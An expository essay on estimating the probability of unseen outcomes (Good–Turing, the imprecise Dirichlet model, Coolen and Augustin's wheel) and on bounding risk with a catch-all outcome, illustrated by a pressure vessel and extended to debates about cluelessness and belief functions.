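The imprecise Dirichlet model leaves some probability for marbles of colours that nobody has listed. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example in which the possible letters are a, b, c and d, and a sample of three contains b, c and b. The missing mass is then the probability of a plus the probability of d. An ecologist might use the missing mass to judge whether the next butterfly she catches will be a new species, and an engineer who has investigated six pump failures might use it to judge whether the next failure will have a new cause.

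Three methods estimate the missing mass without a list of possible kinds. Each uses a different fact about the sample: its size n, the number k of kinds it contains, or the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

### How the methods work

The imprecise Dirichlet model uses only the size of the sample. Its upper probability for a new colour is s/(n + s), as before. Its lower probability is 0, because all the imaginary marbles may have colours already in the sample. With six draws and s = 2, the range is 0 to 0.25.

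Coolen and Augustin's wheel uses the number of kinds. It starts from an assumption the statistician Bruce Hill made about ordered quantities, such as weights. Six weights divide a line into seven intervals, and Hill assumed that the next weight is equally likely to fall in any of them. Colours have no order, so Coolen and Augustin use a wheel instead of a line, and the size of a colour's segment is its probability. Six past spins leave six lines on the wheel, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any of the six slices between them.

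Because nobody knows how the colours are arranged on the wheel, Coolen and Augustin consider every arrangement that fits the data and gives each colour a single unbroken segment, then take the smallest and largest resulting probabilities. Baker (2010), in *Multinomial Nonparametric Predictive Inference*, explains which colours each slice can have. A slice between two lines of the same colour must have that colour. A slice between lines of different colours can have either of those colours, a colour that has never appeared, or a mix of these. If all the lines have the same colour, though, one slice can have a different colour, because a single segment need not go all the way round.

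Suppose the six marbles are one red, three blue and two green. Two slices lie between blue lines, one lies between green lines, and each of the other three lies between lines of different colours. Those three slices could all have new colours, so the upper probability of a new colour is 3/6. Each could instead have the colour of a line next to it, so the lower probability is 0. In general, with k kinds among n observations, k slices could be new, so the upper probability is k/n.

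The rule of one segment per colour is essential. Without it, blue could occupy a sliver of the wheel around each blue line, and the space between two blue lines could have any colour. Each slice could then consist entirely of new colours or entirely of colours already seen. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that, without the rule, their model would give a range of 0 to 1 for every event that is neither certain nor impossible. The rule still allows every distribution of probability over the colours, because gathering the scattered parts of a colour into one segment doesn't change its total probability.

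The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the number of observations, n. For the eleven letters of "abracadabra", in which only c and d appear once, the estimate is 2/11. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing devised it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention one way to justify the estimate, which is to set aside each draw in turn and check whether its kind appears among the others. A draw is new relative to the others exactly when its kind appears once in the sample, so the estimate is the share of such draws. On average, it equals the missing mass of a sample with one fewer draw.

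The table compares the three methods for six draws, with s = 2 for the imprecise Dirichlet model.

| Six marbles | Imprecise Dirichlet | Wheel | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1/6 | 0 |
| One red, three blue, two green | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/6 |
| All different colours | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The Good–Turing figure is an estimate, not a bound. After six blue marbles it is 0, but a colour that makes up a tenth of the bag has a 53% chance of not appearing in six draws. The two upper probabilities, 0.25 and 1/6, are not confidence limits either. If 39% of the marbles are not blue, six draws still come out all blue about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, one can therefore rule out only a missing mass above about 0.39, which is higher than both upper probabilities.

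### Should a varied sample raise the probability?

If six pump failures had six different causes, there are probably more causes to find. If the same worn seal caused all six, a new cause next time seems much less likely. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives a new cause the same upper probability, 0.25, in both cases. Several statisticians objected to this when Walley published the model, and it was one of Coolen and Augustin's reasons for proposing another.

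The objection is really to representation invariance. Someone who accepts that principle may merge all the colours she has seen into one category, "seen before", which accounts for all six draws however many colours it contains. Her probability of a new colour therefore cannot depend on how many colours she has seen. A larger s doesn't help, because it raises the upper probability of a new colour equally for uniform and varied samples.

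The wheel and the Good–Turing estimate both depend on how finely someone records the colours, as well as on how varied the colours are. In Coolen and Augustin's example, one of the three blue marbles turns out to be purple, which raises the wheel's upper probability of a new colour from 3/6 to 4/6 and the Good–Turing estimate from 1/6 to 2/6. If the remaining blue and green marbles then count as light blue, dark blue, light green and dark green, both figures become 1. This makes some sense, because "new" now means a new shade, and new shades are easier to find than new colours. But an engineer could get almost any figure for new causes of failure by describing the old ones in more or less detail.

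Bayesians who use a single prior face the same choice. Zabell (1991) describes a theory of sampling when the number of species is unknown, including a model called the Chinese restaurant process. In the model's basic form, the probability of a new kind is θ/(n + θ), where θ is fixed. This is the imprecise Dirichlet bound with θ in place of s. A later version adds a parameter d between 0 and 1 and changes the probability to (θ + dk)/(n + θ), which grows with k, the number of kinds seen. With θ = 2 and d = 1/2, the probability of a new colour is 0.31 after six marbles of one colour and 0.63 after six marbles of different colours. Mossel and Ohannessian report that language modellers moved from a Dirichlet prior to this later version, and that its estimates closely follow Good–Turing.

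The main argument for the imprecise Dirichlet model is that it can answer more questions. It is a full statistical model of the bag, so it also gives ranges for the proportion of red marbles, and a user can build in what she already knows. The wheel gives probabilities only for future draws, and it covered only the next draw until Baker extended it to several. Coolen and Augustin accept that their model has a narrower use, but reply that people can phrase many practical questions as predictions. They think the imprecise Dirichlet model has succeeded because it uses intervals, not because of its particular formula. With plenty of data and few categories, the two models give nearly the same answers.

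For a very varied sample, the wheel is also less informative than its upper probability suggests. After six different colours, its range for the probability of a new colour is 0 to 1, which allows both that every colour in the bag has appeared and that the next marble is certain to be new. The lower probability of a new colour is 0 in both models for every sample, because no sample can show that the bag contains a colour not yet seen.

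### Purple, or any new colour

Asking whether the next marble will be purple is different from asking whether it will be any new colour. Purple has only one segment on the wheel, so it can fill at most one of the slices between different colours. Its upper probability is therefore 1/n, however varied the sample was. After six marbles of six different colours, the upper probability is 1/6 for purple but 1 for any new colour. For two specific new colours, such as purple and orange, the upper probability that the next marble will be one of them is 2/6.

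The imprecise Dirichlet model gives 0.25 for both purple and any new colour, since all the imaginary marbles may be purple. The Good–Turing estimate is a total for all new colours and gives no way to divide it among them.

For the engineer, purple might stand for a cause of failure that an inspector has suggested but nobody has observed. If six failures have had six different causes, and the only new cause she allows for is the suggested one, she accounts for an upper probability of 1/6 and ignores any cause the inspector didn't think of.

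The wheel's figures also change if she knows how many colours exist. Coolen and Augustin (2007), in *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories*, give formulas for this case. After one red, three blue and two green marbles, the upper probability of a new colour is 3/6 if the number of colours is unknown, 1/6 if there are four, and 0 if there are only three. So someone who wrongly believes her list is complete can use the wheel and still give a new outcome a probability of zero.

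### How accurate can an estimate be?

Statisticians often judge an estimator by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. The minimax risk is the lowest bound on this error that any estimator can guarantee for every distribution. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that for large samples of n draws it is between about 0.25/n and 0.618/n. *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues, 2018) narrowed this range to between 0.570/n and 0.608/n. It also showed that the upper figure is the Good–Turing estimator's largest mean squared error, which occurs when the number of equally common kinds is about 1.17 times the number of draws.

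Acharya and colleagues suspect that some estimator has a better worst case than Good–Turing, because one does when all kinds are equally common. That estimator uses the number of kinds in the sample to estimate how many exist, then calculates what share of them is missing from the sample. But their lower bound means that no estimator can reduce Good–Turing's worst-case squared error by more than about 6%.

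With 10,000 draws, a mean squared error of 0.608/n means that the Good–Turing estimate is typically within about 0.008 of the true missing mass. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is within about 0.035 for at least 95% of samples. This guarantee needs no assumption about how many kinds there are or how common each one is. But it is too loose to distinguish a missing mass of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, since both are well within 0.035 of 0. If the missing outcome is a rupture, the expected loss is a hundred times larger in the first case than in the second.

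To distinguish such cases, an estimator needs a small relative error, meaning the estimate divided by the true value is close to 1. Mossel and Ohannessian illustrate the difficulty with a simple example, adapted here to marbles. Two bags contain almost entirely blue marbles, but 1 marble in 10,000 is another colour in one bag and 1 in a million in the other. A hundred draws from either bag will all be blue at least 99% of the time. When they are, any estimator gives the same answer for both bags, although the missing masses differ by a factor of 100.

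A much larger sample would distinguish these two bags, but no estimator becomes accurate for every distribution as the sample grows. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that for every estimator there is a distribution for which the relative error does not converge to 0.

The proof starts with kinds whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It keeps the first kind and splits each later probability between a pair of kinds, with a quarter going to one and three quarters to the other, in either order. Suppose a sample contains every kind up to the first member of some pair and no later kind. The kinds after that pair have the same total probability as the pair itself, so the missing mass is either 1.75 or 1.25 times the pair's probability, depending on which member got the larger share. The same sample can occur in both cases, so an estimator that gives one answer for it cannot be close to both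 values.

Mossel and Ohannessian show that samples of this kind have a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at sample sizes of 13, 26, 52 and so on, doubling each time. Given any estimator, they can therefore choose the shares pair by pair so that, at every one of these sizes, its relative error exceeds 1 in 10,000 with a probability of more than 1 in 10,000. They did not try to find the largest values for which this holds. The theorem rules out an estimator that becomes arbitrarily accurate for every distribution as the sample grows, but it allows estimates that are good enough in many particular cases.

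An assumption about the rare kinds can make a small relative error possible. The Good–Turing estimate achieves it when rare kinds are so numerous that every sample contains many of them, as happens with words in a language. However, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for a common class of such distributions, the relative error cannot shrink much faster than n to the power −α/2, where α is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when rare kinds are scarcer. If α is 1/2, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many draws. If the probabilities instead fall by a constant factor from each kind to the next, Good–Turing fails, but someone who knows this pattern holds can estimate the factor and calculate the missing mass from it. A linguist has evidence for her assumption from many other texts, but an engineer has much less reason to think that the ways a vessel can fail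 follow any such pattern.

### Recent improvements

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found better estimators for particular distributions. They began with an exact formula for the average missing mass. Let F₁ be the average number of kinds that appear once in a sample of n, F₂ the average number that appear twice, and so on, and let C(n, j) be the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. The average missing mass is

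F₁/n − F₂/C(n, 2) + F₃/C(n, 3) − …,

plus or minus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the first term, with the observed count in place of the average.

Using all the terms removes almost all the bias but makes the estimate more erratic. For a sample of one red, three blue and two green marbles, the sum is 1/6 − 1/15 + 1/20 = 0.15, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.17. For six blue marbles it is −1, which is impossible for a probability. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, the full formula had about the same mean squared error as Good–Turing, because almost all of that error came from variation between samples, not bias.

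The formula can take many equivalent forms, each of which suggests a different estimator. A genetic algorithm starts with one form, makes random changes, and keeps the versions with the lowest predicted error for the sample at hand. In tests on six types of distribution with 100 kinds, the resulting estimators had an average squared error between 76% and 87% of Good–Turing's. They did better in 93% of runs when there were at least as many draws as kinds. In a test on the populations of 104 Australian regions, the true missing mass after 50 draws was 0.476. The 95% interval was 0.32 to 0.64 for Good–Turing and 0.41 to 0.57 for the new method.

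A squared error 20% lower means a typical error only about 11% lower, so the gain is useful but not large. It also depends on the distribution. When all kinds were equally common, an estimator that the algorithm had found for a very uneven distribution did much worse than one found for that case. Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem applies to every estimator, including these.

Someone who runs a plant for years needs to look further ahead than the next draw. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) discusses an estimator by Good and Toulmin for the number of new kinds in a further sample. It works well when the further sample is no larger than the original, but can become unstable when it is larger. After a sample of one red, three blue and two green marbles, it predicts one new colour in the next six draws but 21 in the next eighteen, which is more new colours than draws.

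### What the observer has to notice

Like the imprecise Dirichlet model, all these methods assume that the order of the draws doesn't matter, a property statisticians call exchangeability. This is reasonable for marbles from a well-shaken bag, but much less so for an aging vessel, since a new kind of failure may become more likely every year. A rupture would also end the vessel's record, so a vessel still in service cannot have one in its history. Its long run of safe days is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of draws from a bag.

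The observer must also recognise a new kind when one appears. Coolen and Augustin assume that she knows with certainty whether each observation belongs to a category she has seen before and, if so, which one. If an operator records an unfamiliar gauge reading as "high" because the form has no other box, the count of kinds does not increase, and neither does any estimate based on that count.

Some recent results need even more to be specified in advance. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proves a sharp upper bound on the missing mass that holds with high probability, but for a finite list of classes fixed in advance, so an unseen class is one on the list that has not yet come up. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to machine-learning systems to estimate how often a system in use will meet a state that was too rare in its data.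 The estimate depends on which features of a situation the designers use to define a state.

When an observer recognises new values, these methods can bound or estimate the probability of a missing outcome such as rupture. They cannot do this for corrosion of the vessel's wall, because a corroded wall is not a value of the pressure. Suppose the engineer has 80 readings of normal pressure and 20 of high pressure. The Good–Turing estimate for a new pressure state is 0, and the upper probability is 2/100 on the wheel and 2/102 in the imprecise Dirichlet model. These figures would be the same whether the wall had been corroded at all of those readings or at none.

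These methods come closest to handling missing variables when they are extended to observations that can each have several features. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) estimates how many new features the next observation will show by dividing the number of features seen in exactly one observation by n, the number of observations. If inspectors list every defect they find on 50 vessels, and three of the defects appear on one vessel each, the expected number of new defects on the next vessel is estimated as 3/50. The inspectors do not need to know in advance which defects are possible. But if they never examine the inside of the wall, they will not list the corrosion there, and the estimate will stay at 3/50 even if every vessel is corroded.

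## What does a residual outcome guarantee?

Estimates of the missing mass measure how probable a new outcome is, but the engineer's expected loss also depends on how bad it would be. To account for both, she adds a residual outcome, "anything else", to her list and sets an upper limit ε on its probability and an upper limit M on its loss. Philosophers usually call this outcome a catch-all, and some users of belief functions have a similar wildcard element. The residual outcome includes rupture even if she has never thought of it.

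### The bound and its numbers

The engineer's old credal set C described how probability divides between normal and high pressure. She can keep it if she now treats it as conditional on the outcome being one of these two. If the residual outcome has probability e, each distribution on the longer list divides the remaining 1 − e between normal and high pressure in the proportions given by a distribution in C.

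Let U be the upper expected loss on the listed outcomes. The expected loss on the longer list is then at most (1 − e)U + eM. As long as U is no greater than M, this sum never falls as e rises, so it is largest when e reaches its limit ε:

upper expected loss = (1 − ε)U + εM.

For the vessel, U is 3. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12.97. An outcome with a probability of at most one in a hundred accounts for about three quarters of the bound. The formula looks like the one for ε-contamination, but ε-contamination assigns the doubtful share of the probability to normal and high pressure, while this formula assigns it to an outcome outside the old list.

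The table shows how the bound for the vessel depends on the two limits.

| Largest loss, M | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.05 | 3.47 | 7.7 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 12.97 | 102.7 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 103.0 | 1,002.97 | 10,002.7 | 100,000 |

When ε is 1, the bound is M, which the engineer knew before she calculated anything. If the loss has no upper limit, there is no bound for any positive ε, however small.

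Unlike an insurer whose contract caps the payout, the engineer has no document that gives her M. If she sets M at the cost of the worst accident she can imagine, she is guessing, because she added the residual outcome to allow for accidents she can't imagine. The bound needs only a limit on the average loss when something unlisted happens, which she might estimate from past accidents elsewhere, but one very large accident can greatly change that average.

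Safety engineers often state a guarantee as a probability of failure instead of an expected loss. Suppose the engineer proves that the vessel fails with probability at most δ if the outcome is a listed one. If she counts every unlisted outcome as a failure, the overall probability of failure is at most

(1 − ε)δ + ε.

With δ at one in a million and ε at 0.01, the total is 0.010001. If she then spends years reducing δ to one in a billion, the total falls by about one part in ten thousand. Once δ is well below ε, further work on the listed outcomes hardly improves the guarantee. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems whose guarantees allow a small error rate at each step.

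### Corrosion is not "anything else"

The residual outcome covers rupture but not corrosion, because a day with a corroded wall still counts as "normal" or "high". Corrosion raised the upper expected loss on the listed outcomes to 37, so the correct bound with the residual outcome included is 0.99 × 37 + 10 = 46.63. An engineer who has not considered the wall's condition still calculates 12.97.

She could define the residual outcome more broadly. "Normal" would then mean that the pressure is normal and everything else is as her loss table assumes, and any other situation would count as residual. This covers corrosion, but ε must then be at least the probability of corrosion. If half of all vessels like hers have corroded walls, ε must be at least 0.5, and the bound is at least 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501.5.

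The broader definition also makes ε much harder to estimate from past records, because they do not show which days marked "normal" belonged to the residual.

### An outcome without causes or warning signs

Once rupture is listed by name, the engineer can ask what causes it, what the gauge shows beforehand and whether a thicker shell would prevent it. She can't ask these questions about "anything else", because she has given it only a probability and a loss. A relief valve, a wall inspection and better operator training might each reduce ε, but she can't tell from the bound which to pay for first.

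The bound can help her value precautions that reduce the harm from many kinds of accident. Suppose moving the control room away from the vessel would reduce the largest possible loss from 1,000 to 200. The upper expected loss would then fall from 12.97 to 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 200 = 4.97. But she can use this figure only if she knows that the move would help whatever happened. Moving the control room would protect people from an explosion, but it wouldn't reduce the harm from solvent in the groundwater.

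### Where does ε come from?

The engineer might try to estimate ε from her records. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet model's upper probability for a new outcome falls to one in a million only after about two million observations, or almost 5,500 years of daily readings.

She could instead pool a year of records from 5,500 vessels. This works if the vessels are alike and if a new kind of accident is as likely in one year as in another. But if the vessels are all new, and their shared design has a weakness that appears only after twenty years, she would learn nothing about it from two million safe days.

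Most people who write "anything else: 1%" at the bottom of a list get the figure by judging how complete the list seems, not by calculating it from data. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment and found that people tend to do it poorly.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), used a diagram called a fault tree, which grouped the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as problems with the battery or the fuel system. The full tree had seven branches, the last of which was "all other problems". Some participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch of this tree. Others received a tree without three of the named branches, so the failures from those branches now belonged under "all other problems".

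People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems" and a combined 39% or so under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, three branches missing from one of the shorter trees. People who saw that shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put about 14% there and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated the missing branches.

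Part of the gap may arise because people who see no branch for the ignition file some ignition faults under the battery, which is reasonable when the category is loosely named. The 47% is also other participants' opinion, not a measured rate of breakdowns. Even so, a shortfall of more than two thirds is hard to explain this way, since vandalism, for example, doesn't belong under any of the remaining branches.

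If the engineer underestimated ε by the same factor, its correct value would be about 0.033 instead of 0.01, and her bound would rise from 12.97 to about 36. The factor may not carry over from cars to pressure vessels. It might well be larger, because the experiment tested whether people notice when familiar things are missing, which should be easier than allowing for things nobody has thought of. The participants had at least heard of ignition systems, and many could have named the missing branches if asked.

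*Fault Trees* also reports that adding detail to the branches had only small effects on people's judgements, but splitting one branch into two made the problems on it seem more important. An engineer who replaced "anything else" with "other mechanical problems" and "other human errors" would therefore probably arrive at a larger total. That might correct some of the bias, but it also means that her figure for ε depends on how she words the list.

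### Can anyone judge a catch-all?

Many philosophers doubt that a catch-all can have a sensible probability. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), sets out their reasoning in order to reject it, and traces it to Wesley Salmon, who complained in 1990 of the catch-all's "utter intractability". They argue that people decide how probable a hypothesis is by asking how well it fits the evidence. A catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above", so people can't work out how probable the evidence would be if it were true. These critics conclude that a theory of rational belief should do without catch-alls. Some would let a person compare the hypotheses she has thought of with each other, without assigning them a total probability.

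The difficulty is serious, as a calculation with the vessel shows. Suppose the engineer's model treats each day as independent, with a probability of 0.2 for high pressure. Her catch-all is now a rival to this whole model, "the vessel works in some other way", and she gives it a probability of 0.01. Over the next twenty days she records four days of high pressure in some particular order. Her model gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.000045. But some theory she has never thought of might have predicted the sequence with certainty. If she sets no limit on how well the catch-all could have predicted her data, Bayes' theorem gives it an upper probability of

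0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000045) ≈ 0.996.

Twenty days with exactly the share of high pressure that the model led her to expect have raised the upper probability that the model is wrong from 1% to more than 99%, while the lower probability that it is wrong is now 0. To prevent this, she has to say something about what the unlisted theories predict, which Salmon thought nobody could do reliably.

De Canson replies that people often know useful things about a possibility without knowing its content. In her main example, someone receives a wrapped book and has thought of only two kinds it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. If the recipient knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists later abandoned may likewise expect current ones to be abandoned. Both can judge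 how likely the catch-all is because they know something about their own lists. The giver tends to choose books that are not on such lists, and theories on such lists tend to fail.

She adds that ordinary hypotheses, like catch-alls, can be hard to judge. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a theory of fundamental physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "something else" may understand none of the three. The person with the wrapped book may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems, but be fairly sure that the book is neither. Some ordinary hypotheses are therefore harder to judge than some catch-alls, and a rule against using hypotheses that are hard to judge would exclude much of what people want to reason about.

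On the standard Bayesian view that de Canson defends, catch-alls are required. Ω covers every possibility, and anyone who has a probability for rain also has one for "not rain", which is a simple catch-all. When the person with the book first hears of short stories, her "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Adding a missing outcome is therefore a refinement, because the catch-all already included it. On this view, the engineer's mistake was to treat {normal, high} as if it were Ω.

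De Canson shows that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, and her examples suggest that the engineer could get a better ε from the record of earlier lists than from inspecting her own. Suppose that 40 similar plants listed possible accidents, and that 6 of them had an unlisted accident within ten years. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 then gives an upper probability of 8/42, or 0.19, that the engineer's plant will also have an unlisted accident within ten years. If such a plant has only one unlisted accident in the decade, the upper probability of one on a randomly chosen day is 0.19/3,650, or about 0.00005. With M at 1,000, the engineer's bound is about 3.05.

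This figure depends on the plants being comparable and on somebody having noticed and recorded every unlisted accident. Forty lists with known results can be more informative than a century of daily readings from one vessel, because each list directly tests how well engineers foresee accidents.

De Canson's examples give a reason to think that the catch-all is probable, and a rough argument is enough for that. The engineer's task is harder because a safety guarantee needs a reason to think that the catch-all is very improbable, so her evidence has to rule out even small probabilities. De Canson suggests that an imprecise probability might suit a catch-all when evidence is scarce, though she does not develop the idea. She finds it curious that several critics of catch-alls recommend imprecise probabilities for other cases of severe uncertainty but not for this one. The engineer's range from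 0 to ε is an imprecise probability. By using a range, the engineer avoids falsely claiming to know the exact figure, but she still has to justify the upper end.

### When does the residual change a decision?

Suppose the engineer has to choose between two relief valves, A and B. Under every distribution on the listed outcomes, the expected loss is 3 lower with valve A than with valve B.

If the residual outcome has probability ε and loss M with both valves, it does not affect which valve the engineer should buy. Each valve's worst-case expected loss becomes (1 − ε) times its old value plus εM, so A still has the lower worst case for any ε below 1. She should, however, charge more for insurance on the vessel.

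The residual outcome can change the decision when one option avoids it. Suppose she could remove all risk by shutting the vessel down, at a cost of 8 a day, and she judges each option by its worst-case expected loss. If she considers only the listed outcomes, running the vessel has a worst case of 3, so she keeps it running. Including the residual outcome raises that worst case to 12.97, so she shuts the vessel down.

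Now suppose the loss from an unlisted event may depend on the valve. It is between 0 and 1,000 for each, and she has no idea which valve would do better. In the least favourable case for A, the residual outcome has probability ε and costs 1,000 with valve A and nothing with valve B. A's advantage is then

3(1 − ε) − 1,000ε,

which is positive only if ε is less than 3/1,003, or about 0.003. If she prefers an option only when it is better under every distribution she allows, she has a clear preference for A below this value and no preference above it. In general, if an action is better by d on the listed outcomes and the residual losses could differ by D, the preference survives only while ε is below d/(d + D).

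A worst-case chooser would still buy valve A at any ε below 1, because she assesses each valve separately and the largest residual loss is 1,000 for both. The engineer's decision rule, as well as ε, therefore determines whether ignorance about unlisted events leaves her without a preference. The worst-case rule favours A at every ε below 1 here because the two limits happen to be equal. If she set the limits at 1,100 for A and 1,000 for B because those were the largest losses she could imagine, the rule would favour B once ε exceeded 3/103, or about 0.03.

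### From a murky catch-all to no preference at all

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni made an argument of this type about a much larger question. He asks whether people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, are ever justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences. He concludes that they are not and should suspend judgement.

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026) quotes the argument in three steps. First, to justify such a preference, a person needs grounds for expecting that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, she has no such grounds if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, her understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, because there is so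 much she has not thought of.

The third step depends heavily on the catch-all. DiGiovanni argues that almost nothing limits what it might contain. The possibilities people have thought of are a biased sample, since people tend to notice what interests them or what their colleagues discuss. New considerations have also repeatedly reversed the apparent value of an action. Research on how to control AI systems, for example, looks plainly useful until someone points out that it might help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

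The threshold for the valves shows why the scale of the question matters. If a donation saves one more life than its alternative on the listed consequences, and the unlisted consequences could differ by a million lives in either direction, the preference disappears once ε exceeds about one in a million. Nobody could be that confident of having listed all the important consequences of an action for the whole future. DiGiovanni does not extend the argument to everyday choices, where people understand the mechanisms and have long experience of success. He also accepts that people can have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

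DiGiovanni seems to be right that we can't assume unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. If they did, the residual outcome would have the same expected loss under every action and would drop out of the engineer's comparison. He argues that each newly discovered consideration changes what one should expect of those still undiscovered, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the balance stayed exact. Not knowing which valve would do better in an unlisted accident gave the engineer no evidence that they would do equally well.

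Thornley has a better reply, which accepts most of DiGiovanni's assumptions. Suppose someone knows so little about a claim X that her credal set includes probabilities for it below 0.01 and above 0.99. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. If she compares the certain life with either gamble, each option is better under some distribution, so she has no preference. But she can also toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. If p is the probability of X, the expected number of lives saved is

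½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50,

whatever p is. The coin toss is better than the certain life under every distribution in her set, so by DiGiovanni's own standard she is justified in preferring it.

With finitely many actions and a closed, convex credal set, if an action is not best under any distribution in the set, then some random choice among the other actions is better under all of them. DiGiovanni's conclusion that no preference is ever justified is therefore false whenever such an action exists.

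Real actions of this type are harder to identify. Thornley's example was a donation of exactly 5 dollars to a particular charity, because no amount of reflection would show that 5 dollars does more good than both 4.99 and 5.01. A commenter pointed out that the donation might be exactly as good as its neighbours, and so could still be tied for best. Thornley agreed that this comparison fails as a test, and instead asked directly whether an action could be the best one available, which he admits is much harder to answer.

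Jesse Clifton, who helped judge a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, raised a different difficulty. Once the coin has landed, the person faces one particular gamble and no longer has any reason to prefer it to the certain life. She knows this before she tosses the coin, so if she follows a rule that requires her to prefer the toss, she is making a plan that she will have no reason of the same kind to carry out.

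Randomising would not help the engineer either. When ε is above 0.003, each valve is better than the other under some distribution in the set. A coin toss between them has an expected loss halfway between theirs, so it is worse than A under some distributions and worse than B under others. Thornley's rule permits either valve, because it is to choose an action that is uniquely best under some distribution in the set, for example by picking one distribution and maximising expected value.

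Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. One judge said that being best under some distribution is "a very thin form of support" for an action, because the same action may look terrible under another. This objection is fair, but it concerns what to do with Thornley's rule and does not refute his counterexample.

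Magnus Vinding, another prizewinner, objected to the all-or-nothing standard for preferences, under which a single distribution can rule out a preference that holds under all the others, and proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Suppose the listed losses are exactly 0 with valve A and 3 with valve B. With ε at 0.01, the ranges of expected loss are 0 to 10 and 2.97 to 12.97. The midpoints differ by 2.97 and the half-widths add up to 10, so the degree of preference for A is about 0.3. It is about 1 when ε is 0.003 and about 0.03 when ε is 0.1.

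This is closer to how a sensible engineer would react, since her preference weakens gradually as the residual grows instead of vanishing at one exact value. But the degree depends heavily on M, the largest loss. If she sets M at 2,000 instead of 1,000, the degree at ε = 0.01 falls by half, and she has no good reason to choose either figure. One of the judges objected similarly that the edges of a person's credal set are too vague to support such a calculation.

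Other critics question whether unawareness is as deep as DiGiovanni supposes. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, points out that someone who meets a new argument often already had all the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. He would treat this kind of unawareness as an unfinished calculation. His account fits the corrosion case well, because every engineer knows that steel corrodes. It gives us a good reason to keep thinking, but it doesn't limit what we might discover by doing so, and therefore doesn't supply a value for ε.

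*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes the simpler objection that a question can be difficult without being impossible to judge reasonably. The essay treats the claim that nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated, as far too strong to accept in advance. This is clearly right for the vessel, because the forty earlier lists gave an upper limit of about 0.00005 on the daily probability of an unlisted accident, far below the 0.003 at which the preference for valve A disappears. With that limit, valve A would remain the better choice even if the residual losses could differ by 57,000. No such record exists for comparing actions by their effects on the whole future, because nobody has yet been able to check a list of those effects against what happened.

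## Can the outcome space be left open or enlarged later?

An engineer who adds "anything else" to her list of outcomes still has a closed list, because every outcome is now either named or covered by "anything else". Researchers who work with belief functions have tried to leave the list open instead. Economists have more often started with a closed list and asked how people should revise their probabilities when they discover that something is missing from it.

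### Belief functions and the empty set

A belief function divides a total mass of 1 among sets of outcomes, rather than among single outcomes as a probability distribution does. Mass on a set supports the true outcome being in that set, without favouring any of its members. The belief in an event is the total mass on its non-empty subsets, and its plausibility is the total mass on the sets that overlap it. Suppose the engineer puts 0.7 on {normal}, 0.1 on {high} and 0.2 on {normal, high}. Her belief in high pressure is then 0.1 and its plausibility is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the same as the lower and upper probabilities from her credal set.

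Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a murder witness who is 70% reliable and reports that the killer was a man. Someone who thought beforehand that a man and a woman were equally likely would ordinarily put the probability of a man at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets's theory assigns a belief of only 0.7 to a man and the other 0.3 to the set {man, woman}, because an unreliable report supports neither.

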